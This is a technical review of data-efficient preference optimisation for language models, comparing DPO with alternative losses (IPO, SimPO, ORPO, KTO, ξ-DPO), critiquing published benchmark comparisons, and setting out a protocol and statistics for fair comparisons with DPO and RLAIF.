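A user with attentiveness η = 0 chooses at random, and one with η = 1 is fully careful. Suppose a fully careful user picks the better model with probability μ = 0.74, and each user makes 50 comparisons. A fully careful user will then pick the better model about 37 times, give or take 3, and a user choosing at random will pick it about 25 times, give or take 4. Cai and Li estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, infer each user's level from their record, and discard the labels of the least attentive.

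In one test, 400 simulated users each made 50 comparisons, with a reward model standing in for careful judgement. Discarding the lowest-ranked 20% of users improved DPO despite the loss of data.

| Models that wrote the responses | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, true attentiveness known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
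| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When all users make the same number of comparisons and share the same μ, ranking them by attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they picked the better model. This limits what the method can add. At μ = 0.98, a team could always mark Qwen 7B's response as chosen, as in delta learning, and agree with careful users in 98% of cases without collecting any user choices. Users' choices are most informative when the models are equally good, but in that case the filter cannot separate careful users from careless ones.

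The filter also can't distinguish unusual taste from carelessness. It will discard the votes of someone who reads every answer closely but prefers the smaller model's shorter replies, because they will look no more reliable than someone clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their prompts differ, which could help if people with similar needs ask similar questions.

### What still has to be supplied

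The table sets these methods beside RLAIF. The judge calls are those needed to build the training pairs, after any labelled seed.

| Method | What the team must supply | Calls to a separate judge | Whose preferences the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | A competent judge, often stronger than the policy | At least one per pair | The judge's, guided by its instructions |
| SPA and SSAPO | 2,000 labelled pairs | None | The seed annotators', as extended by the policy |
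| GEM | 3,000 labelled pairs | None | Partly the annotators', partly the policy's own certainty |
| Delta learning | Two models of clearly different quality | None | Nobody's directly; the policy learns how the two models differ |
| Best of many samples (Xiao and colleagues) | A strong reward model | Up to 400 scores per prompt | Those of the people or models that labelled the reward model's data |
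| User comparisons | Many users and two different models | None | Mostly those of users who favour the better model |

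## Whether a different loss function needs fewer pairs

The methods described so far change the training pairs or the source of their labels. Many researchers have instead kept the pairs and replaced the DPO loss. Four well-known replacements are IPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. They mostly save computation or a training stage, and only KTO changes what annotators have to do.

### Four losses and what they save

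Let Δ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ). This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, however large Δ already is. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target instead:

( Δ − 1/(2τ) )²

At τ = 0.1 the target is 5. The pair in the earlier worked example, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, already has a difference of 5, so IPO doesn't push it further, while DPO still gives it a weight of 0.38. Stopping at a target should limit overfitting, so IPO may plausibly do better on small datasets.

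IPO's target is the same for a narrow win and a clear one, and is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can therefore reach a loss of zero while the rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one. For example, if the reference model gives the rejected response e⁸ (about 3,000) times the probability of the chosen one, the rejected response is still e³ (about 20) times as probable when the loss reaches zero.

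SimPO drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token as the reward and require the chosen response to win by at least γ:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Because SimPO has no reference model, training Llama-3-8B with it took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than an ordinary DPO run. Meng and colleagues note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately, though few implementations do. SimPO still needs a judgement for every pair.

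ORPO drops both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add a comparison to the SFT loss:

−log p(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ( log odds(y⁺ | x) − log odds(y⁻ | x) )

The p in this formula is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and the odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose p is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one. The SFT term raises the chosen response's log p with a gradient of size 1. At λ = 0.1, the value used for Mistral-7B, the comparison term adds only 0.1 to that gradient and lowers the rejected response's log p with a gradient of size 0.08. ORPO therefore mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.

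Mistral-7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone had a win rate of 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zephyr, which was trained from the same base model with SFT on other conversations and then DPO on UltraFeedback, had 11.0%. The standard errors are about one point, so the two models performed about equally well. ORPO didn't need the extra SFT examples, but it used the same preference data. Skipping SFT may also reduce quality, since Meng and colleagues got better results from ORPO when they started from an SFT model.

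KTO drops the pairing. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses marked good or bad. With r as the implicit reward, the losses are

−λ₁ σ( r − z ) for a good response and −λ₂ σ( z − r ) for a bad one

where z is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each kind. (The version that Meng and colleagues print has a plus sign before the second term, which would make bad responses more probable.)

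KTO also treats hard examples differently from DPO. Its gradient is largest when r equals z and shrinks as r moves away from z in either direction. A response marked good whose reward is 5 below z has a weight of less than 0.01, whereas a DPO pair with a margin of −5 has a weight of 0.99. KTO therefore gives very little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also means the model learns little from correct labels on the examples it gets most wrong.

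KTO's labels are easier to collect than comparisons because a thumbs-up button can supply them, but it is less clear that KTO needs fewer labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that it matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Splitting 10,000 comparisons gives 10,000 good and 10,000 bad responses, and dropping 90% of the good ones leaves 11,000 responses in total. Someone collecting these from scratch would need 11,000 ratings instead of 10,000 comparisons, but annotators would read only 11,000 responses instead of 20,000. That is a real saving if people can rate a response as reliably on its own as beside another.

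| Loss | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | One comparison per pair |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | One comparison per pair |
| SimPO | No | Yes | One comparison per pair |
| ORPO | No | No | One comparison per pair |
| KTO | Yes | Not if the pretrained model is good enough | One rating per response |

### Chat scores on the same pairs

A different loss could still reduce the number of pairs needed if it helps the model learn more from each one. Meng and colleagues trained four models on about 60,000 pairs each and tuned each loss separately. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

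| Loss | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

Only SimPO beat DPO, by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and much of that gain depends on γ. Setting γ to zero lowered SimPO's score on the Mistral base model from 21.5 to 16.8, not far above DPO. Finding a good γ takes extra runs. Trying every combination of the settings that Meng and colleagues list would take 48 runs for SimPO and 12 for DPO, so a team that tunes from scratch could easily lose the 20% it saves on each run.

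All of these scores are for the full dataset, so they don't show how many pairs SimPO would need to reach DPO's score.

### Nineteen alternatives to DPO under one set of conditions

Papers that introduce a loss usually find that it outperforms existing ones. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested many losses in OXRL, a framework that keeps the model, data and optimiser the same and changes only the loss. In the main experiment, Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and Li measured accuracy on the 1,319 test problems.

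With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by luck. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so p had to be below 0.0026.

| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.36 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | – | – |
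| SimPO | 38.23 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

None of the 19 losses was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

The evidence is too weak to support Li's estimate of an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. DPO's own accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. With five seeds and a strict threshold, an alternative would have had to beat DPO by roughly six points to pass, and ORPO's four-point lead did not pass.

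A bug also prevented the seed from changing the order of the data, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended training with the same loss value. Identical runs should have given identical accuracies, but the paper reports a spread in accuracy for every loss function and does not explain why. Li fixed the bug and retrained SFT and four of the preference losses with three seeds each. SimPO was again about ten points behind DPO. IPO averaged 52.2% against DPO's 49.1%, and its worst run beat DPO's best, so IPO may well be slightly better than DPO on this task.

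ORPO may have ranked first because it is the only loss compared here that consists mostly of SFT. In the corrected runs, SFT on GSM8K's model solutions scored 54.4%, more than any preference loss in those runs.

### SimPO with unsuitable settings

Li says each alternative ran with its published default settings, but the settings listed for SimPO are β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. A β of 0.1 is normal for DPO, where β multiplies a sum over all the tokens in a response, but in SimPO it multiplies an average. For a solution of 150 tokens, SimPO would need a β of 15 to scale the log-probability as much as DPO does at 0.1.

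The ratio γ/β shows the effect. It is the lead in average log-probability per token that the chosen response needs to reach SimPO's target.

| Run | β | γ | γ/β | Required ratio of average token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
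| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-7B base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Li, all models | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 148 |

No token can have a probability above 1, so a ratio of 148 would require the rejected solution's tokens to average below 0.7%. Probabilities that low are typical of gibberish, and the rejected solution is the model's own earlier attempt. No realistic pair gets near the target, so the loss barely reduces a pair's weight as its lead grows. A pair with no lead has a weight of 0.62, and a pair with a lead of 1 per token, which is already large, still has 0.60. At the settings for the Llama-3-8B base model, the weight would drop from 0.73 to 0.27 over the same range. SimPO with the target ratio of 148 therefore has almost no weighting, and Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO without its weighting could make a model degenerate.

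The 11.5-point deficit was therefore measured with a badly configured SimPO. The experiment found no other significant differences. Better settings might not remove the whole deficit, because SimPO can be weak at mathematics even when tuned. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, the Llama-3-8B base model trained on UltraFeedback solved 31.5% of GSM8K problems with SimPO and 38.7% with DPO. On two of the other three models, SimPO was ahead by less than a point.

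The other losses in OXRL also shared one learning rate, 10⁻⁶. Meng and colleagues found that the learning rate had a large effect on results and that the best rate differed between losses, so tuning could also change the ranking of the remaining alternatives.

### Rankings that change with scale and task

Li repeated part of the comparison on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The strict score counts an answer only if it is in the expected format, while the flexible score accepts other formats. All the columns except the last show strict scores.

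| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 | – |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to scale rather than to LoRA, which the 7B models used, because LoRA made little difference at 3B.

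The reversal depends on the scoring method. On the flexible score, SimPO is four points behind DPO at 7B. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of good formatting, but the model may also be writing more after it gives the right answer. Flexible scoring usually takes the last number in the output, so such a response can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO on the strict score is also small for a test of this size, and the seed bug means that each 7B figure is in effect a single run.

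Formatting distorts the 3B results even more. On the flexible score, the starting model solved 63% of the problems, while the models trained with SFT, DPO and SimPO solved 41% to 44%. Training made them much worse, even though the strict scores for SFT and DPO went up.

Li then tested the 1.5B models on other benchmarks. The best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but 0.54 points apart on MATH, which has harder problems, and an average of 0.47 points apart on three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense. The GSM8K gap is between SimPO and SGRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scored 58.0%. DPO, IPO and KTO were already within 3.2 points of one another on GSM8K.

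Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model was trained for. A simpler reading is that training on school mathematics barely affected anything else. The starting model averaged 59.3% on the general benchmarks and the trained models scored 59.0% to 59.5%, so these benchmarks cannot be used to judge which loss trains better. On MATH, the full range of scores is smaller than the standard error of a single score, so SimPO's rise to second place there is not meaningful.

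Li's study leaves open whether a different loss function would need fewer pairs for chat models, because chat preference data covers many kinds of prompt and judges reward tone and completeness as well as correct answers. Li acknowledges that human preferences might rank the losses differently. The study's most useful finding is that settings and answer formats can raise or lower a loss's score by ten points, which is more than the gains claimed for most new losses.

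### ξ-DPO and other recent variants

New losses continue to appear, and several aim to make SimPO easier to tune. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, replace both β and γ with one number. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The method computes their relative gap,

m = ( a⁺ − a⁻ ) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

which always lies between −1 and 1, and minimises

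LeakyReLU( ξ − m )²

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. If a⁺ is −0.8 and a⁻ is −1.2, m is 0.4/2 = 0.2. With a target ξ of 0.35, the loss is (0.35 − 0.2)² = 0.0225, and training widens the gap. Once m passes 0.35, the pair has almost no further effect. Without LeakyReLU, the loss would pull such pairs back towards the target. When Fan and colleagues removed it, the length-controlled win rate of one Llama model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

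Before training, they computed m for every pair and set ξ to a high percentile of those values, the 95th if a strong reward model ranked the responses and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The two Llama columns use data labelled by different reward models.

| Loss | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weaker reward model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger reward model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B |
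|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2 | 51.9 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| ξ-DPO | 47.1 | 57.5 | 33.2 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 2 to 3 points and DPO by 5 to 13. The largest lead, on Mistral, owes something to a weak baseline, because Meng and colleagues had reported 26.8% for DPO on that model. Changing only the reward model raised DPO by almost 12 points, more than any change of loss did on the Llama model.

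The new setting is easier to choose than β and γ, but a poor choice can still badly hurt performance. With the stronger reward model's data, using the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th lowered the Llama model's win rate to 19.2%, below the 24.0% it had before training.

Fan and colleagues trained every loss on the same complete datasets and compared final scores, so this evidence doesn't show whether any of the losses needs fewer pairs. Any saving from ξ-DPO would be in the number of tuning runs.

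The same is true of RMiPO, which Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. It gives each pair its own γ, which shrinks when the prompt raises the probability of the chosen response much more than that of the rejected one. It reportedly reduces training cost by 15–20%.

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, modified a DPO variant so that a response stops contributing once its implicit reward passes a threshold. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval by 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 for each score. The "resource constraints" in the title refer to model size, and they did not reduce the number of pairs.

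### What a more data-efficient loss would look like

A loss that needs fewer pairs has a steeper learning curve up to the target score, but a higher score on the full dataset doesn't show that the curve is steeper.

In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, SimPO gained far more than DPO from randomly selected pairs, but only with a large dataset. A team that could afford only a few thousand labels would miss most of that advantage.

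A direct test would train models with DPO and the alternative loss on, say, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 60,000 pairs, with several seeds at each size. Both losses would need separate tuning at each size because the best β can change with the number of pairs, as it did for BeeS.

The ranking of the losses might well change with the number of pairs. ORPO consists mostly of imitation, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT was the best use of a budget below about 1,000 examples, so ORPO could lead on the smallest sets and fall behind on larger ones. IPO's target should help most where DPO overfits, which is also on small sets. Both losses scored below DPO in the chat comparison on 60,000 pairs, but that result is weak evidence of how they would do on 1,000. Testing this on small models would not cost much. Li estimates that all of the roughly 240 OXRL runs, including evaluation, took about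 $705 of processor time.

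## Designing a fair comparison with DPO and RLAIF

When researchers compare a new method with DPO, they usually change other things too. The new model may have trained for fewer steps, on better responses or with more carefully chosen settings, and any of these can change the win rate more than the method does. A fair comparison keeps these factors the same or measures their effects separately.

### The protocol in order

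These steps are for a team that wants to know whether its method needs fewer labels than DPO or RLAIF.

1. Start every run from the same SFT checkpoint, and use that checkpoint as the reference model.
2. Fix the pool of training prompts. Keep some other prompts for tuning and a separate set for the final test.
3. Fix the model that writes the responses. If the new method learns from its own responses, DPO should get on-policy responses too.
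4. Fix the judge that labels the pairs, and count every call to it.
5. Fix the final evaluation, and use a different judge for it, to avoid the weakness of the DeepMind experiment, where one simulator did both jobs.
6. Write down the label budgets, the target score and the number of random seeds before training anything.
7. Tune every method with the same number of trials, then train the final models with new seeds.

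Some methods change two things at once. For example, an online method with active selection changes both where the responses come from and which pairs get labels. An extra run with fresh responses but randomly selected pairs separates the two effects.

The new method then needs several runs to compare it with.

| Comparison run | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The starting model, with no preference training | The whole gain |
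| DPO on the full labelled set | What the saved labels would have added |
| DPO on a random subset of equal size | The effect of choosing pairs |
| SFT on the chosen responses | Whether the comparisons add anything to imitation |
| RLAIF with the same judge and number of calls | Whether a reward model makes better use of the labels |

The random subset is easy to leave out, but it can overturn a result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used SFT to train models to reason in Greek. They selected about 15,600 of their 59,000 reasoning examples by scoring them for good reasoning structure, but the same number of random examples worked just as well. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) also trains on the half of the data that its rule ranks lowest. This is a useful extra check because, if a rule finds good pairs, the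 pairs it rejects should be worse.

### Equal passes or equal steps

With 128 pairs in each batch, one pass through 60,000 pairs takes 469 training steps, and one pass through a selected 6,000 takes 47. If both runs make one pass, the model trained on the full set gets ten times as many steps. If both runs take 469 steps, the model sees each selected pair ten times and may overfit. The table shows the runs that separate the effect of pair quality from the effect of training length.

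| Training pairs | 47 steps | 469 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Selected 6,000 | One pass | Ten passes |
| Random 6,000 | One pass | Ten passes |
| All 60,000 | Same as one pass through a random 6,000 | One pass |

The difference between selected and random pairs within a column is the effect of selection. At 469 steps, the difference between the random 6,000 and all 60,000 is the benefit of having more distinct pairs. A paper that compares only one pass through the selected pairs with one pass through the full set mixes these effects with the effect of shorter training. This problem affected the full-set baseline for BeeS.

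The bottom-left run needs its own learning-rate schedule. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards zero over the planned length of the run, so a checkpoint saved at step 47 of a 469-step run differs from the final checkpoint of a 47-step run.

For a claim about labels, each method should get the number of steps that works best on the tuning prompts, because a team with 6,000 labels can train on them for as long as it likes. Requiring equal passes or equal steps is not quite right for such a claim. The runs in the table then help explain the gain.

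### Equal tuning instead of equal settings

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much DPO depends on its learning rate and β. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on Olmo 3's Dolci preference data, using at least nine combinations of the two settings per model, and tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks. They repeated the nine shared combinations on UltraFeedback.

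For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart on a chat evaluation, which means the best model would beat the worst about 84% of the time. The best DPO model was only 176 points ahead of the SFT checkpoint, so training with the worst settings made the model worse.

This table gives the best of the nine shared combinations on each dataset. The last column shows how the best settings for Dolci perform on UltraFeedback. A 0 means they were also the best of the nine there, and a 1 means they were the worst.

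| Model | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Loss from reusing Dolci settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

Settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes either. On Dolci, with some extra combinations included, the best learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the 1.7B model to 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the 14B model. Among the nine shared combinations, the best for the 1.7B model was almost the worst for the 4B model.

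Training length may partly explain the difference between the datasets. One pass took 2,031 steps on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback, about a quarter as many, and the 8B and 14B models did best with a learning rate four times as high on UltraFeedback. The higher rate may have made up for the shorter run, but it is hard to be sure because β changed too and the best UltraFeedback learning rates were the highest of those tried. If training length is part of the reason, it matters for data-efficient methods, because training on a tenth of the pairs usually means a shorter run too. However, a lower learning rate helped Deng and colleagues on a small selected subset, so a team can't assume which way to adjust it.

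Choosing the settings with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs is a quick but unreliable shortcut. Mahadik and colleagues found that it gave models about halfway between the best and the worst, and the correlation between the loss ranking and the benchmark ranking was only 0.10 to 0.18. β is part of the loss, so losses at different values of β are not directly comparable. But even with β fixed, the correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

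Short runs were a better guide. On Dolci, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. Short runs can mislead the team if it stops them too early. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model's chat scores was 0.08 at step 96 and 0.72 at step 144. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so some of the differences between settings could be chance.

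Using the same settings for every method therefore favours whichever method they suit. *LSC-DPO* (2026), a study of a modified DPO loss, shows how large this effect can be. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 19.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the new loss had 22.7%. At β = 0.1, a common default, the rates were 8.7% and 19.1%. A loss that still works with a poorly chosen β is useful, but for a team that tunes DPO, the 3.5-point lead at β = 0.01 is a better estimate of the new loss's benefit than the 10.4-point lead at β = 0.1. The shared settings in Li's OXRL study created the same kind of problem for SimPO.

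Every method should get the same number of tuning trials, over a range of settings suited to that method. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the team should extend the range. Mahadik and colleagues found that the 8B model did best with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ on chat benchmarks and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on benchmarks with fixed answers, so the team has to decide in advance which scores it will use for tuning.

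### When the judge is better than the teacher

RLAIF can look more effective than it is if the judge is a better model than the one that wrote the SFT responses. In 2023, developers commonly trained open models with SFT on responses from GPT-3.5, then with DPO on comparisons made by GPT-4. The second stage introduced both a different type of training and a better model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these mattered.

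They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For RLAIF, they ran SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest with GPT-4 as judge. They compared this with SFT alone on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts.

RLAIF could raise the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's responses. But SFT on GPT-4's responses did at least as well as RLAIF for every base model, even though GPT-4 also judged the final test, which should have favoured RLAIF. When GPT-4 also wrote the SFT responses for RLAIF, training on the preference comparisons added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

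Sharma and colleagues suggest why SFT on a stronger model's responses can outperform RLAIF. Comparing a weak model's own responses can only favour the best of what it already writes, whereas SFT can train it on better ones. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, the teacher's responses ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than RLAIF on the student's own responses.

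However, Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but used one learning rate and one β for every DPO run. Given the results of Mahadik and colleagues, better settings might have made RLAIF more competitive.

Later work supports the warning but does not show that comparisons are useless in general. Pan and colleagues found that DPO with rejected responses from the policy barely beat SFT on the chosen responses. However, Geng and colleagues improved a model's mathematics using chosen responses from a model slightly weaker at mathematics, which is hard to explain as imitation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, repeats the warning and describes AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias.

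An RLAIF comparison therefore needs an additional SFT run on the judge's own responses to the same prompts. This run uses no comparisons, so if it reaches the target score, no labels are needed. It may also be cheaper. Sharma and colleagues point out that a language model must read two responses to compare them, which can cost more than writing one.

A fair comparison also has to state the number of judge calls. Labelling 5,000 pairs in both orders takes 10,000 calls, whether the labels are used for DPO or to train a reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores every new response, so at 256 responses per training step, the same 10,000 calls would cover only 39 steps.

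### Separating data, algorithm and reward model

A comparison of DPO with the original form of RLAIF should give both the same labels. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, using human and AI preference data and starting from a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. They gave DPO and the reward model the same pairs and cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. They averaged scores over several categories of benchmark.

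| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points, but changing the dataset moved the DPO score by up to 6.3 points. If a new algorithm is tested on new data and DPO on old data, an improvement from the data could therefore easily be mistaken for one from the algorithm. The number of pairs was a poor guide to quality. In a separate test with DPO, 9,270 pairs from the HelpSteer dataset gave an average score of 58.0, and 158,530 pairs from HH gave 58.1.

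Ivison and colleagues then changed only the reward model, from 13 to 70 billion parameters. When the larger model picked the best of 16 responses, the average score was 4.2 points higher than with the smaller one. After PPO, the average was only 0.6 points higher, mostly because of better mathematics scores. A team that tests its reward model only by having it pick responses could greatly overestimate the improvement from RLAIF.

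Reinforcement learning can also use unlabelled prompts. PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62% with the larger reward model and prompts from the benchmark's training set. The protocol should specify whether RLAIF gets extra unlabelled prompts, since ordinary DPO can't use them.

### How large a difference has to be

A win rate on 805 prompts is an estimate, because another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different result. If each prompt is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is

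√( p(1 − p)/n )

At a win rate of 32%, the standard error is √(0.32 × 0.68/805) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two models with similar win rates, the standard error is √2 times as large, about 2.3 points, if the results are independent. The difference has to reach 1.96 times that, or 4.6 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Many of the gains in earlier sections are smaller than that.

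The formula can also help check published tables. Pang and colleagues report a standard error of 1.32 percentage points for DPO at a raw win rate of 16.8%, as the formula predicts. For Selective DPO at 30.4%, they report 1.76, but 805 scores between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard error above 1.63. One of the two figures is therefore probably wrong, unless some prompts were missing. A standard error of 1.76 would fit a win rate of 50%.

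The 4.6-point threshold is too strict when both models answer the same prompts, because some prompts are easy for both and others are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each prompt first, which gives

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results across prompts. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again 1.6 points and the threshold falls to 3.2. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this is typical. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score.

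Here is how it works with invented counts for DPO and a new method, each compared with the same baseline.

| | New method wins | New method loses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO wins | 170 | 88 |
| DPO loses | 120 | 427 |

Of 805 prompts, DPO wins on 258 (32%) and the new method on 290 (36%). The difference of 4.0 points comes entirely from the 208 prompts where only one method wins. Its paired standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 and excludes zero. An unpaired calculation gives a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval from −0.6 to 8.6. A length-controlled win rate needs a different calculation because it comes from a statistical model. A team can repeatedly draw 805 prompts with replacement, use the same draw for both methods and recalculate the difference each time.

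The smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect is larger than its significance threshold. If the true difference and the threshold are both 3.2 points, the experiment will miss the difference about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 4.6 points even with pairing. Under somewhat more favourable assumptions, Miller calculates that an evaluation needs roughly 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference with that reliability.

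Sampling several responses to each prompt and averaging their scores also makes smaller differences detectable. In Wang's example with 164 programming problems, the difference needed for significance fell from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature for this purpose because it changes the model's behaviour.

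The judge also adds noise. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that repeated GPT judgements of identical content varied more on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on MT-Bench. If a test contains related questions, or several responses to each prompt, the standard error calculation must treat each group as one unit. Miller found that ignoring this could make a standard error three times too small. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library for paired and grouped comparisons. These mistakes seem common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that reported standard errors are typically 40 to 60% too small.

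### Why one training run is not enough

Error bars calculated from prompts describe only one trained model. Retraining with the same method but a different random seed changes the order of the data, and sometimes the initial values of added weights, which produces a different model with a different score. Testing the first model on more prompts doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one SFT configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they studied. By their calculation, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% reliability would take about 11 seeds per method, and a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Most of the variation came from one bad run, so these estimates are rough.

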